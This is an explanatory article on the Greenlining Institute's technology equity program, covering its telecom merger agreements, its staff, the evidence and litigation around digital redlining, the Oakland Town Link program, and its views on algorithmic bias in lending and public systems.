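# The Greenlining Institute's technology equity program: origins, staff and agenda

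## How Greenlining came to work on technology, and who ran the program

The Greenlining Institute is a racial-equity advocacy group in Oakland, California. Its technology equity program works on internet access, the use of personal data, and software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. The Institute's name is meant as the opposite of redlining, the now illegal practice of denying loans and services to neighborhoods because of their residents' race. Greenlining means deliberately directing investment and opportunity into formerly redlined neighborhoods, with the goal of closing the gap in household wealth between racial groups. The technology program argues that unequal broadband access, misuse of data and biased software repeat the exclusion of redlining in new ways.

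John Gamboa and Bob Gnaizda formed the Greenlining Coalition, an informal multiracial alliance of community groups, in 1979. According to the Greenlining Institute's *Celebrating 30 Years of Greenlining for a Just Future*, one of the coalition's first campaigns led California to require its largest utilities and telephone companies to report how much of their contracting went to businesses owned by women, minorities and disabled veterans. The coalition also pressed banks to lend in poor neighborhoods. On March 8, 1993, the coalition incorporated the Institute as a nonprofit.

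In 1996, Greenlining was already bargaining with telephone companies over the digital divide (the gap between people who have internet access, a computer and the skills to use them, and people who do not). That anniversary history traces the Institute's work on the problem only to a 2020 broadband report. Both founders knew the industry. Gamboa had spent twelve years at Pacific Bell and AT&T, specializing in minority marketing and outreach. Since 1970, Gnaizda, a public-interest trial lawyer, had practiced before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator that reviews telephone company mergers.

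### The 1997 merger and its technology fund

In April 1996 SBC Communications, a Texas telephone company, applied to take over Pacific Telesis, the parent of Pacific Bell, which served three quarters of California's residential telephone customers. Under section 854 of the California Public Utilities Code, the CPUC could approve a merger of this size only if telephone customers received at least half of its forecast economic benefits. The CPUC also had to judge whether the merger was, on balance, in the public interest.

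Two CPUC judges recommended that the companies refund $590.5 million over five years, or about 74 cents a month on an average bill of $31. The companies hinted that they might call off the merger. They had also offered the Community Partnership Commitment, which Pacific Bell had negotiated with about 100 community and nonprofit groups, including Greenlining. It was an early community benefits agreement, a contract in which a company promises money, jobs or services to a community affected by its project or merger. Gamboa argued that a $50 million technology fund would do more good than refunds spread over millions of customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PacTel, SBC to Protest Refunds, Restrictions*. Consumer groups wanted customers to get a larger share because customers' payments had built the network that SBC was buying.

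The fund, called the Community Technology Fund, was the largest item in the agreement. It would pay for access to advanced telecommunications in underserved communities. Among the other promises, which the California Public Utilities Commission listed in its March 1997 decision, were:

- $1 million a year in extra corporate giving for three years
- continued customer service in several languages
- $100,000 a year for seven years toward a task force on universal telephone service
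- up to $200,000 a year for five years for a think tank on the needs of underserved communities
- grants of up to $3 million a year for nine years, if other telephone companies matched them

The commissioners settled on a much smaller figure than their judges had, putting the forecast benefits at $495 million and allocating half, about $248 million, to customers. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Denying Rehearing and Modifying D.97-03-067* (1997) settled the details, some of which the first decision had garbled. Customers would get $213 million as credits on their bills over five years. The other $34 million was the net present value of the $50 million technology fund, which would be paid at $5 million a year for ten years. (At the CPUC's discount rate of 10 percent, ten such payments, the first made at once, have a present value of about $33.8 million.) Public Advocates'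 *Underserved California communities win huge benefits under PUC approval*, an account by a law firm that represented several of the signatories, gives the fund's length as five years, but the regulator's orders clearly specify ten.

The California Public Utilities Commission held that Pacific Bell's shareholders were paying for the fund. Yet it counted the $34 million toward the half that the law reserved for customers, and it ordered that the same sum go back into bill credits if the companies withdrew from the fund. Without the fund, every customer would probably have received a slightly larger credit. The commission estimated in its news release that the credits would be $3 per customer a year, which puts the cost of the fund at about 50 cents per customer a year for five years. Gamboa's argument looks fairly strong at that price, at least if the grants were well spent.

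The Office of Ratepayer Advocates, the CPUC's own consumer advocate, objected that the real beneficiaries would be the groups that received the awards. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, liked the idea but objected to two of the clauses. One released Pacific Bell from its payments if the CPUC decided that the law required different or additional financial obligations, which gave the groups that had signed a stake in keeping refunds down. The other barred recipients from using the money to advocate against the interests of any signatory, including Pacific Bell. TURN and the Utility Consumers' Action Network, a San Diego consumer group, called the second clause a restraint on free speech.

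TURN applied for a rehearing. Greenlining, its frequent partner the Latino Issues Forum, and many of the other signatories opposed the application. In November 1997 the CPUC refused the rehearing but gave TURN much of what it wanted. It barred all utilities from sitting on the committee that would award the grants and from helping choose its members. It also required Pacific Bell to account for the spending each year. Finally, it freed recipients from restrictions imposed by any signatory whose interests might differ from theirs, which nullified the advocacy clause. Greenlining had opposed TURN's application as a whole, so its opposition does not by itself show that it supported that clause.

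California requires utilities to cover the reasonable costs of groups that contribute substantially to a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decision, and lets the utilities recover the money through their rates. Greenlining and the Latino Issues Forum asked for $273,960. The CPUC's *Opinion Awarding Intervenor Compensation* (1998) granted them $152,801.82. The commissioners found the two groups' contribution substantial, but on a "narrow issue", the partnership agreement. They cut the claimed hours by 25 percent because the work duplicated that of Public Advocates, much of it was outreach to groups that were not clearly clients, and the final terms had gone against the two groups' advice on rehearing. They also cut the hourly rates, allowing Gnaizda $260 instead of $350, which was still the highest rate the program had approved for any attorney, and Gamboa $125 instead of $250.

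### Two more mergers

The next big merger produced a similar fund. In 2000, Bell Atlantic combined with GTE, which also had a telephone business in California, to form Verizon. Greenlining and the Latino Issues Forum helped negotiate a Community Collaborative Agreement with the companies. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Substantial Contribution to Resolution of Issues* records that they rallied community groups behind the agreement and surveyed customers about their preferences. TURN argued that shareholders should pay for the agreement. The commission declined to require that but adopted many of the customer protections TURN proposed. According to the commission, fees for the case came to $268,108.93 for Greenlining and the Latino Issues Forum and $146,113.66 for TURN.

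Verizon launched the resulting $25 million fund in 2001 and promised to pay it in yearly installments of $2.5 million through 2010. A committee of Greenlining, Verizon and 18 other organizations picked an independent foundation, which chose the grantees. Gamboa welcomed the fund as a way to reduce the digital divide.

In 2005 SBC returned to the CPUC for approval to buy AT&T. Greenlining joined TURN and other consumer groups in a protest that April. On September 6 Greenlining and the Latino Issues Forum signed a separate deal with SBC, which the parties called the Greenlining Agreement. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Opinion Approving Application to Transfer Control* (2005) describes the agreement's main promise, a $47 million increase in charitable giving over five years. SBC had been giving $6.6 million a year in California and AT&T about $2 million, or a combined $43 million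 over five years. The merged company would give $90 million, paying $15 million a year for two years and $20 million a year for three. SBC also accepted a good-faith goal of sending 60 percent of the new money to underserved communities or to nonprofits that mainly serve them. It would try to raise the share of its purchasing that went to minority-owned businesses from 25 percent in 2006 to 27 percent in 2010, and it would join a statewide task force on broadband.

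The commissioners adopted the agreement and went further, ordering the companies to pay $9 million a year for five years, $45 million in all, to a new nonprofit, the California Emerging Technology Fund (CETF). CETF was to make broadband available throughout the state by 2010, especially in underserved communities, and to get people to use it. SBC could count no more than half of the $45 million toward the $47 million it had already promised, so the two commitments together were worth at least $69.5 million in new giving. The commissioners expected a parallel order in the merger of Verizon and MCI to bring CETF's starting endowment to $60 million, and hoped that matching grants would raise the total to $100 million.

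They gave the companies a limited place on CETF's board. The CPUC would appoint four members, SBC three (only one of them an SBC employee) and Verizon one, and those eight would choose four more. There was again a limit on advocacy, but this one was narrower and came from the regulator. At least $5 million was for telemedicine, and recipients could not use those grants for policy work.

TURN and the Office of Ratepayer Advocates objected that the Greenlining Agreement was a settlement, and that the signatories had to give the other parties notice and hold a conference before signing it. The CPUC disagreed because the agreement did not settle the case, and called it "little more than a common position by certain parties and their experts". A larger difference from 1997 was that the commissioners exempted this merger from the rule that gives customers half of the benefits, against the recommendation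 of their own judge and the arguments of TURN. Charitable money therefore no longer displaced part of a mandatory credit, and was among the few direct benefits that Californians could expect from the deal.

How much credit Greenlining deserves for CETF is less certain than it later suggested. In 2020 it told the California Public Utilities Commission that it had been responsible for creating the fund. The Commission's *Opinion Granting Awards for Intervenor Compensation* (2006) had described Greenlining's agreement as "one catalyst" for the decision to enlarge the fund. The same ruling also credited the Community Technology Foundation of California, a product of the 1997 merger, which had argued for a separate fund of at least $100 million. Greenlining received $199,924.41 of the $224,798.91 it requested, a much better result than in 1998.

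### Advocacy and company money

Critics attacked these agreements from opposite directions. Sonia Arrison, a free-market opponent at the Pacific Research Institute, a California think tank, watched the first public hearing on the AT&T merger and likened the demands of Greenlining and other groups to blackmail. In TechNewsWorld's *Special Interests Threaten Telecom's Future*, she argued that such payments discourage investment and so reduce jobs in the communities they are meant to help. She also reported that the foundation set up after the 1997 merger had raised little money elsewhere in almost ten years and would soon run out of its original money. Her point about funding is harder to answer, because a fund that depends on the next merger is not a stable way to pay for internet access.

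Consumer-side critics feared that corporate money would weaken Greenlining's advocacy. Multinational Monitor's *Greenlining, Whitewashing?*, published in March 1999, reported that major corporations had supplied over 80 percent of the Institute's $1.1 million budget in 1997. Union Bank gave $235,000, Southern California Edison $114,494 and Merrill Lynch $88,489. The article's main example was Greenlining's decision in 1998 to side with the utilities against Proposition 9, a ballot measure that would have rolled back a bailout of their bad nuclear investments. Harvey Rosenfield, the measure's main proponent, asked Gamboa whether the Institute was unwilling to oppose its funders. Gamboa answered that the measure would have undone affirmative action gains that minority groups had spent two years negotiating.

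Gamboa acknowledged that companies gave in the hope of softening the Institute's advocacy, adding, "I don't know if it does or not." In the Institute's defense, Gamboa said that State Farm, Sumitomo Bank, San Diego Gas & Electric and Bank of America had all stopped giving after it opposed them. Gamboa also said that around 1993 Pacific Bell offered a marketing contract worth $6 million to $16 million if Greenlining would not oppose the spin-off of the company's cell phone business. Greenlining turned it down and fought the spin-off, unsuccessfully. By 1998 the corporate share of the budget had fallen to about 65 percent, partly because the Institute was earning more from fees in regulatory cases.

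Gnaizda saw the same pressure on other groups. When SBC sought permission to sell long-distance service in California, it recruited hundreds of business and civic groups to back its application. Gnaizda told the Los Angeles Times in 2002 (*Playing All the Angles--but One*) that SBC had used its influence to convey to community groups how important it was to testify. He said many of them believed there was an implicit message, which SBC did not need to spell out.

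None of this proves that a donation changed a position Greenlining took. The protest in April 2005 and the agreement that September are as consistent with ordinary hard bargaining as with the critics' suspicion. The clearest evidence for the critics is the 1997 advocacy clause, because the contract itself tied money to silence, and it took other groups to get the clause removed. But some of the skeptics later valued what the deals had brought in. A TURN spokeswoman, quoted by Consumer Watchdog in a later fight over telephone regulation, counted the money for community partnership and consumer education among the things "we won" in the 1997 merger.

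### Against T-Mobile and Sprint

By the time T-Mobile applied to buy Sprint, Greenlining was the one attacking a telephone company's deal with a nonprofit, CETF. T-Mobile had signed memoranda of understanding with CETF and the National Diversity Coalition, and in March 2020 a CPUC judge's proposed decision relied on both documents in recommending approval of the merger. The Greenlining Institute (2019) had already filed a brief opposing the merger, arguing that T-Mobile had promised no real improvement in the diversity of its board, workforce or suppliers.

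Goodman (2020) began *The Greenlining Institute's Opening Comments on March 11, 2020 Proposed Decision* with the merger's effect on competition. California's attorney general had found that the merger would probably harm competition in 18 local markets, including Los Angeles and San Francisco–Oakland. In those markets, the standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, would exceed 2,500, a level that regulators presume to be anticompetitive. The proposed decision acknowledged only that concentration would rise, and Goodman asked for an explicit finding of harm to competition.

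The memorandum with CETF came off worse. It left T-Mobile almost sole control over how to meet its obligations, Goodman argued, and it had no meaningful provision for transparency. Nor did it mention communities of color, although Greenlining had sought CETF's creation partly for their sake. The attorney general's office, which had no stake in the quarrel between the two nonprofits, also thought the enforcement terms looked weak. Goodman found a plain inconsistency in the diversity conditions as well. The draft told the merged company to increase its spending with diverse suppliers substantially, then set a goal of 21.5 percent, when T-Mobile and Sprint together had already reached 28.23 percent in 2018. (Goodman's own remedy was not free of slips: the text asks for 38.85 percent, Sprint's figure, and the appendix for 28.85.)

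Greenlining's position had changed considerably since 1997, when it urged the regulator to adopt a company's promises and opposed the consumer group that wanted them tightened. The filing objected to promises that nobody could enforce, not to merger agreements in general. Goodman asked the CPUC to order T-Mobile to honor both memoranda, weak as they were, along with the conditions set by federal agencies, so that the regulator could enforce them.

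### The people and their titles

In the early cases, the Institute's leaders and general staff did the work. Gnaizda, the general counsel, claimed 288 hours on the AT&T merger in 2005, more than anyone else at the Institute. Itzel Berrio, another attorney, claimed 123. Gamboa was executive director.

The technology program had its name by April 1, 2020, when Paul Goodman signed the T-Mobile comments as Technology Equity Director. Vinhcent Le was technology equity counsel, then senior counsel for economic equity, and later interim director of Economic Equity. He also worked on California's privacy rules and appeared in a video on technology in the Greenlining Institute's *2023 Annual Report*. Several fellows worked with Goodman and Le, including Gissela Moya, Christine Phan and Angel Lin. The Harvard research group metaLAB listed another, Serena Oduro, as a Technology Equity Fellow with an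 interest in AI policy and Black feminism.

Le's change of title matches how the Institute came to describe the work. Its anniversary history credits the 2020 broadband report to the Economic Equity team, although Goodman held a technology title that year, and lists Town Link, a local program in Oakland, under the same heading. The Institute still used the technology label in 2026, when Liza Paudel was senior program manager for tech equity and led its technology policy and legislative advocacy. Paudel came from grantmaking and research rather than utility law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Liza Paudel*. Paudel had previously worked at the Omidyar Network, where the work included the governance of generative AI, and had been a fellow in AI ethics at the Jain Family Institute.

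## Digital redlining: the program's case on broadband and the evidence for it

Digital redlining is worse or more expensive internet service in low-income neighborhoods and communities of color, whether or not anyone intended it. It is one possible cause of the digital divide, but a family with excellent service available may still lack a computer, the skills to use it, or the money for the monthly bill. Much of the argument over Greenlining's broadband work is about how much of the divide comes from the service companies offer and how much from what residents can afford.

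The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, was using the term "digital redlining" by 2017, when it published *AT&T's Digital Redlining of Cleveland*. The report drew on data that internet providers file with the Federal Communications Commission. According to the summary in *Digital redlining* (Skinner, Levy and Burtch, 2023), the report found that AT&T was much more likely to offer its newest and fastest service in middle- and high-income suburbs than in high-poverty blocks inside the city limits.

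### The 2020 report

Vinhcent Le and Gissela Moya brought the idea to California in the Greenlining Institute's *On the Wrong Side of the Digital Divide* (2020). They wrote that "areas that were redlined by banks in the past are digitally redlined today" and that providers spent millions on new networks in wealthy neighborhoods while ignoring low-income communities of color.

Most of the report is about six people with little or no internet access, four in Fresno and two in Oakland, whom Greenlining interviewed before the pandemic. Amanda, a 28-year-old in Fresno, lived with her husband and three children on $1,200 a month, so a $60 internet plan would have taken 5 percent of the family's income. Some interviewees said they could pay at most $15 a month. Pitch, a 16-year-old who was learning web design, struggled to do her assignments on a phone. "Miss A", a disabled Oakland resident in her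 mid-60s, was taking a class in nonprofit management and relied on public libraries to get online, so she had to drop the class when they closed in 2020. Because the six were chosen for their poor access, their accounts can't show how common the problem is, but they illustrate fairly well why a smartphone is a poor substitute for a home connection.

The claim about redlining rests mainly on a map of Oakland and its surroundings, which Le and Moya compared with official redlining maps from the 1930s. They found a close resemblance but gave no measure of the overlap. The colors on the modern map combine internet speed, the share of households with internet, and the cost of service relative to household income. If the same connection costs $60 a month in two neighborhoods, the yearly total of $720 is 3.6 percent of a $20,000 income and 0.36 percent of a $200,000 income. The poorer neighborhood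 scores ten times worse on cost, although the company has treated both alike. Adoption also tends to rise with income. Since formerly redlined neighborhoods are still more likely to be poor, the two maps would look somewhat alike even if every provider offered identical service everywhere.

The map shows reasonably well where getting online is hardest, but it is weak evidence of how companies behave. Le and Moya cited better evidence, a finding that fiber service and competition were scarcer in low-income areas and communities of color, especially in poor areas with many Black residents. The footnote numbers in their report are off by one, but the finding appears to come from a 2019 policy brief by the Connected Cities and Inclusive Growth project. In a later summary, Le described the result more cautiously, as a correlation between a lack of broadband and past redlining.

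Le and Moya wrote in the report that Latino households were only about one third as likely as White ones to have home internet, and also that they were 21 percent less likely. These figures cannot both be right. If the first were correct, at most about a third of Latino households could have had home internet, even if every White household did. Le and Moya cited a 2019 poll for the California Emerging Technology Fund for the one-third figure and no source for the other.

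National polling supports a gap close to the smaller one. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 81 percent of White adults, 71 percent of Black adults and 68 percent of Hispanic adults subscribed to broadband at home, according to KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*. The Hispanic rate was 16 percent lower than the White rate.

The one-third figure may be a misstatement of "three times as likely to lack internet". If 90 percent of White households were connected and the Latino rate was 21 percent lower, about 71 percent of Latino households would be connected. That would leave 29 percent without service, nearly three times the 10 percent of White households. The same mistake could explain the report's claim that the wealthiest Californians were 16 times as likely to have home internet as the poorest, which would mean that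 at most 6 percent of the poorest were connected. The Greenlining Institute's press release, *New Report Looks at Life on the Wrong Side of the Digital Divide*, repeated both figures.

Le and Moya proposed three remedies:

- a requirement that every provider market and offer a plan of at least 50 megabits per second (Mbps) for $10 a month to people earning up to twice the federal poverty line
- a statewide fiber network
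- public money to help cities, wireless companies and smaller firms compete, since most Californians could choose between only two providers

Most of the existing low-income plans ran at 10 to 15 Mbps. These proposals have the advantage of not requiring proof of discrimination, which is hard to establish. But the $10 plan would bind new and small providers along with the incumbents, which might discourage the competition that the report also wanted. It could also conflict with federal law. A cable industry group has argued that the FCC can stop states from regulating broadband rates, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*.

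### Cost, demand and the old maps

The providers' best argument is that a network costs a great deal to build before it earns anything, so a company builds first where it expects enough subscribers to repay the cost. Low incomes and weak computer skills reduce the number of likely subscribers, and low density raises the cost of reaching each one. A company that builds this way will serve richer places sooner without intending to harm anyone. Even the FCC, when it adopted strict rules in 2023, found "little or no evidence" that intentional discrimination was holding back access.

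Population density explains much of the broadband gap in rural areas but much less of the difference between two neighborhoods in the same city, where the argument from cost and demand is stronger. Greenlining's side can reply that a household without service is just as badly off even if the company meant no harm. If redlining helped make a neighborhood poor, then investing according to income continues that exclusion.

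Some evidence goes beyond slow investment to pricing. Techdirt's *Court Partially Reverses Trump Attacks On Law That Tried To Make Sure* (2026) cites a 2022 investigation by the news organization The Markup, which found that AT&T and three other providers offered very different speeds for the same price. Poorer and less White areas disproportionately got the worst deals. Weak demand is a less obvious explanation for charging full price for a slower line than for delaying an upgrade.

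Skinner and colleagues tested the link to redlining directly. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighborhoods from A ("best") to D ("hazardous"), based partly on the race and origins of their residents. The researchers laid modern census boundaries over 8,868 of these neighborhoods in 196 metropolitan areas and compared two measures of broadband across the grades.

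The first measure was the service providers told the FCC they offered between 2014 and 2019. It showed almost no difference between A and D neighborhoods for cable, fiber and most kinds of telephone-line service. This counts against the claim that companies ignore formerly redlined areas, but the data are crude. A provider could count an area as served if it offered service to a single household there, so a neighborhood with fiber available to one home could look the same as one with fiber on every street. The researchers also left out speeds because the filings gave only advertised maximums.

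The other measure came from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which asks people what they actually have at home. Here the researchers found a steady gradient:

| 1930s grade | People with broadband at home |
|---|---|
| A | 93.2% |
| B | 91.0% |
| C | 88.7% |
| D | 87.5% |

These percentages cover only people who have a computer at home, so they leave out many of the least connected.

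Income made a much larger difference than the old grades did. In households earning over $75,000 a year, 92 to 95 percent of people had broadband, depending on the grade. In households earning under $20,000, the share was just over 50 percent in D neighborhoods and 64 to 67 percent in A neighborhoods, which suggests that income does not fully explain who has broadband. Race mattered as well. About 90 percent of Black residents in A neighborhoods had broadband, compared with 93 percent of White residents in D neighborhoods.

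Skinner and colleagues concluded that the gaps are not merely a matter of consumer preference and can be linked to past housing policy, but the link is a correlation. They could not use the census data to examine race and income together within each grade, so they could not say how much of the difference between grades would remain among people of the same race and income. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of the segregation and poverty the maps recorded. The study supports Greenlining's later wording better than the original. People in formerly redlined neighborhoods are somewhat less likely to have broadband at home, but the study does not show that providers withhold it from them.

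### Intent or effect

The legal dispute is also about the difference between what companies intend and what their policies do. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told the FCC to write rules against "digital discrimination of access" based on income, race, ethnicity, color, religion or national origin, while taking technical and economic feasibility into account. Congress did not specify whether a policy had to be deliberately discriminatory to break the rules (disparate treatment) or could break them through its results alone (disparate impact).

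In November 2023, the FCC voted 3 to 2 to cover both. Under the rule, a company whose policy produced unequal access would have to prove that genuine technical or economic limits justified it. Besides internet providers, the rule covered contractors, infrastructure owners and anyone else who affected access. Nathan Simington, who dissented, objected that businesses in other fields can defend a policy by citing any legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest, while this rule would make providers sacrifice profit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Appellate Decision Rejecting FCC Overreach* complains that the rule covered pricing, credit checks and marketing campaigns.

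Industry groups sued, and on May 6, 2026 a unanimous three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule in *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. Federal Communications Commission*. Judge James Loken reasoned mainly from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has read three older civil rights laws, on employment, age and housing, as covering unintended effects. Each has a phrase about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The broadband statute has no such phrase, and Loken took the ordinary meaning of discrimination to involve intent. The panel also held that the FCC could regulate only broadband providers.

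The FCC had two good counterarguments. The FCC pointed out that one section of the Fair Housing Act also lacks the phrase about results, yet the Supreme Court applied it to unintended effects. Loken answered that the Court had relied mostly on the neighboring section, which has the phrase, and on later amendments that assumed such liability existed. The FCC also argued that an intent-only reading would make the feasibility clause pointless, because the disparities came from neutral business decisions. Loken replied that feasibility would still matter when a complainant tried to prove intent from indirect evidence.

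The FCC's finding about intent helped the providers, but it also means a rule limited to intent may achieve very little. Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026) quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, calling what remains "a tool that catches almost nothing". He may be overstating slightly, because income is on the statute's list. A company that deliberately passed over an area because its residents were poor might still have to show that serving them was not feasible.

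The immediate practical loss was small. The FCC had never used its authority in a case, according to Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity*. The agency still has a duty to write new rules, but its chairman, Brendan Carr, voted against the old ones and welcomed the decision. As of early December 2026, the agency appears not to have replaced them.

In 2024 Assemblymember Mia Bonta, an Oakland Democrat, introduced a California digital discrimination bill, AB 2239, partly in case the federal rule was overturned, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Lawmaker Trying to Pass Digital Discrimination Law* (2024). The bill covered discriminatory effects as well as intent. The California Senate's analysis, *AB 2239 (Bonta)* (2024), gives a definition that lists race, ethnicity, color, religion and national origin but not income, so a policy that disadvantaged poor areas would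 have broken the law only if it also had an unequal effect on one of the listed groups. In July the legislature widened the companies' defense from technical and economic feasibility to any "legitimate business impediment", as the text in CalMatters' *AB 2239* (2024) shows. The Senate Appropriations Committee killed the bill on August 15 by holding it. Communications Daily's *Calif. Digital Discrimination Bill Stalls in Appropriations* (2024) reports that Bonta blamed the broadband industry.

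### Town Link

While these arguments went on, Greenlining was also helping people get online through the Town Link program. It began planning the program with the City of Oakland in late 2020, when nearly 94,000 residents lacked an internet connection or a computer. According to *Achieving Digital Equity* (Le and Phan, 2023), Greenlining recruited 18 organizations and handled their contracts. Ten local groups that residents already trusted received $10,000 each to find participants, hand out laptops and act as "digital navigators", who help people with connections, devices and skills over repeated meetings. Five job-training groups received $15,000 to $25,000 each to support students of coding and other advanced skills. The other three partners supplied teachers, refurbished laptops and help with enrolling in subsidies.

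The partners did most of this work in 2022. They ran 17 six-week courses for 230 residents, supported 91 students in advanced training and distributed 260 laptops. Their outreach got to more than 9,600 people, but that figure includes people contacted through flyers, text messages and social media, and does not measure how many households signed up for internet service. Four of the ten local groups continued as digital navigators after their grants ended. The program was very small compared with the problem, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how many participants would have got online anyway.

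The partners also surveyed 766 residents, seeking out people likely to have trouble getting online. Le and Phan state that the results do not represent Oakland as a whole. Of the respondents, 67 percent had a home internet subscription, compared with a census estimate of 83.7 percent for the city. Among the roughly 290 respondents with household incomes of $20,000 or less, the figure was 58 percent. Some comparisons rest on very few responses. Le and Phan report that Black and Latino respondents earning $40,000 or less were about 10 percent more likely than White ones to lack a subscription, but the survey included only about 40 White respondents across all incomes.

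The most useful findings are about why discounts go unused. Among respondents with home internet who earned $20,000 or less, only 55 percent had a low-cost plan ($30 a month or less). About two thirds of all respondents had not heard of the Affordable Connectivity Program, the federal subsidy that would have made such plans free for eligible households. Those who knew about it but had not enrolled most often said that signing up was difficult. Others found the cheap plans too slow. One respondent gave up after the cable company gave out the wrong phone number and then could not process the application. This evidence fits poorly with the providers' argument about weak demand, since many of these people were already paying for more expensive service, but it does not show that companies refused to build in their neighborhoods. It suggests that a $10 plan would need simple enrollment and good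 publicity to do much good.

### What happened to the federal money

Le and Phan advised other cities to enroll residents in the Affordable Connectivity Program and to apply for grants under the Digital Equity Act, a $2.75 billion part of the 2021 infrastructure law. The subsidy program ran out of money and ended in June 2024, about a year after they published this advice.

President Trump announced on May 8, 2025 that he was ending the grants, calling the act unconstitutional because it took race into account. NDIA, which had won an award of more than $25 million but never received it, sued to restore the competitive grant program for cities and nonprofits. Congress had listed eight groups that the grants should serve, including veterans, rural residents, people with low incomes, and members of racial or ethnic minorities. On July 15, 2026, Judge John D. Bates of the U.S. District Court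 for the District of Columbia held in *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Donald Trump et al* (2026) that listing racial or ethnic minorities was an unconstitutional racial classification, but that the rest of the law could stand without it. The government then committed to restoring the program.

Town Link's priority groups included Black, Latino and Indigenous residents. Under the ruling, the government cannot consider the race of the people a project would serve when awarding these grants. Le and Phan also advised concentrating on neighborhoods with few connections and on the poorest residents. That advice should still be usable, and following it might reach many of the same people.

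KFF Health News reports that the government aimed to open a new round of applications in December 2026 and that NDIA will have to apply again. The lawsuit did not cover the separate grants to states, and the future of California's $70 million award remained unclear.

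## Privacy and algorithmic fairness: what the program proposes and who disagrees

Companies and public agencies feed the data people leave behind online into automated decision systems, such as software that screens loan applicants. Gissela Moya and Vinhcent Le set out the program's view of these systems in the Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021). They define algorithmic bias as automated decisions that favor some groups over others without justification. Under this definition, a gap between groups counts as bias only if it is unjustified, and much of the disagreement is about who should decide that and what information they should be allowed to see.

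### How bias gets into a model

Le and Moya trace most bias to developers' choices, not to any wish to discriminate. A developer first has to choose an outcome to predict, which means turning a vague idea such as productivity into something measurable. If an employer counts hours worked, the model will tend to rank women lower, because women do more of the childcare. Counting emails sent might give a different ranking. Le and Moya also give a real example, a hospital system that used a forecast of patients' future costs to decide who needed extra care. The forecast was accurate, but Black patients typically used less care than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less money. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

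The developer then chooses the inputs, and accurate data can still mislead. Researchers ran PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, on Oakland's arrest records. It picked out Black neighborhoods at twice the rate of White ones, although drug use was about the same across racial groups. The forecasts followed where police had already made arrests. Gore-Mann and Le (2022) similarly argued in *Discrimination in Technology*, a presentation to a California task force, that the effects of redlining survive in the data behind current decisions.

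Training data, the past examples in which a model finds patterns, can cause problems by including too few examples of a group or by reflecting an organization's history. When women supplied only 25 percent of the X-ray images used to train a diagnostic model, it was significantly worse at finding chest diseases in women, and balanced data removed the difference. Amazon trained a recruiting model, which it later dropped, on ten years of resumes, mostly from men. The model marked down resumes containing the word "women's", even though Amazon had not made gender an input. More resumes of the same kind would not have helped, because the pattern came from the company's own history.

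### A lender that never sees race

Le and Moya describe a bank whose old records show unfairly high interest rates in a mostly Black ZIP code. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two ZIP codes have 1,000 borrowers each, all equally likely to repay. The first has 800 Black and 200 White borrowers, and the second has 100 Black and 900 White borrowers. Loan officers have been charging 5 percent in the first and 4 percent in the second. A developer then trains a model to predict the rate from income, credit score and ZIP code, but not race.

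Income and credit score don't account for the extra point, so the model attributes it to the ZIP code and still charges 5 percent in the first ZIP code and 4 percent in the second. Black borrowers pay 4.89 percent on average and White borrowers 4.18 percent, a difference of about $1,400 a year on a $200,000 loan. The overcharge also affects the 200 White borrowers in the first ZIP code, but not the 100 Black borrowers in the second.

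Deleting the ZIP code may not help much, since other data, such as a borrower's schooling or internet history, can stand in for it. Training the model on repayment instead of old prices would work better here, because everyone repays at the same rate. But if the higher prices had pushed some borrowers into default, the records would make the first ZIP code look riskier than it would have been at fair prices.

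Discrimination law offers two ways to challenge the bank. Disparate treatment means the bank intended to discriminate, or based its decision on a protected trait such as race. This model has no race data, so a borrower would have to prove that the bank chose ZIP codes as a substitute for race. Disparate impact covers a rule that appears neutral but does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a protected group. The surcharge fits because it falls mostly on Black borrowers and their risk does not justify it. If ZIP code predicted default, the bank would have a much better defense.

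A borrower may never learn that a model set the price. Le and Moya are still fairly hopeful about algorithms, because a loan officer can lie about motives, or not know them, while a model leaves records. A court could examine the algorithm, its training data and its objective function, which is the quantity it predicts or maximizes.

### How good the evidence is

Le and Moya's primer collects other people's cases and adds no new data. Not all of the cases show bias. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and only 8 percent of its charges held up on appeal. An Arkansas program cut hundreds of people's home care and other medical benefits, and a single error in it harmed an estimated 19 percent of the state's Medicaid beneficiaries. Le and Moya concede there was no evidence that either system made more mistakes about one race or sex than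 another. The cases strongly support a right to understand and contest a decision but offer only weak evidence about race. In a March 2025 letter to the White House, *Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, the Institute used the Michigan case again, this time as an example of government waste.

The lending evidence is also more favorable to algorithms than the report's claim, in a heading, that mortgage algorithms "continue to overcharge" Black and Brown borrowers. Robert Bartlett and three colleagues at UC Berkeley estimated in 2019 that Black and Latino borrowers paid $765 million a year more for mortgages than equally qualified White borrowers. They also found that online lenders overcharged these borrowers less than traditional lenders did. On those figures, replacing a loan officer with software reduces discrimination but does not end it. A footnote in the report cites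 a contrary paper by Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo, who argued that other parts of the loan price explain the gap in interest rates.

Later research has mostly made the problem look smaller. In the final, 2022 version of their study, Bartlett and colleagues lowered their estimate to just over $450 million a year. They found that online lenders had smaller racial gaps on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, but about the same gaps as other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In the published version of their study, Bhutta and Hizmo found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates but lower upfront charges, and that the two differences offset each other. They then studied loan denials with Daniel Ringo and found that credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the racial gap, leaving one or two percentage points.

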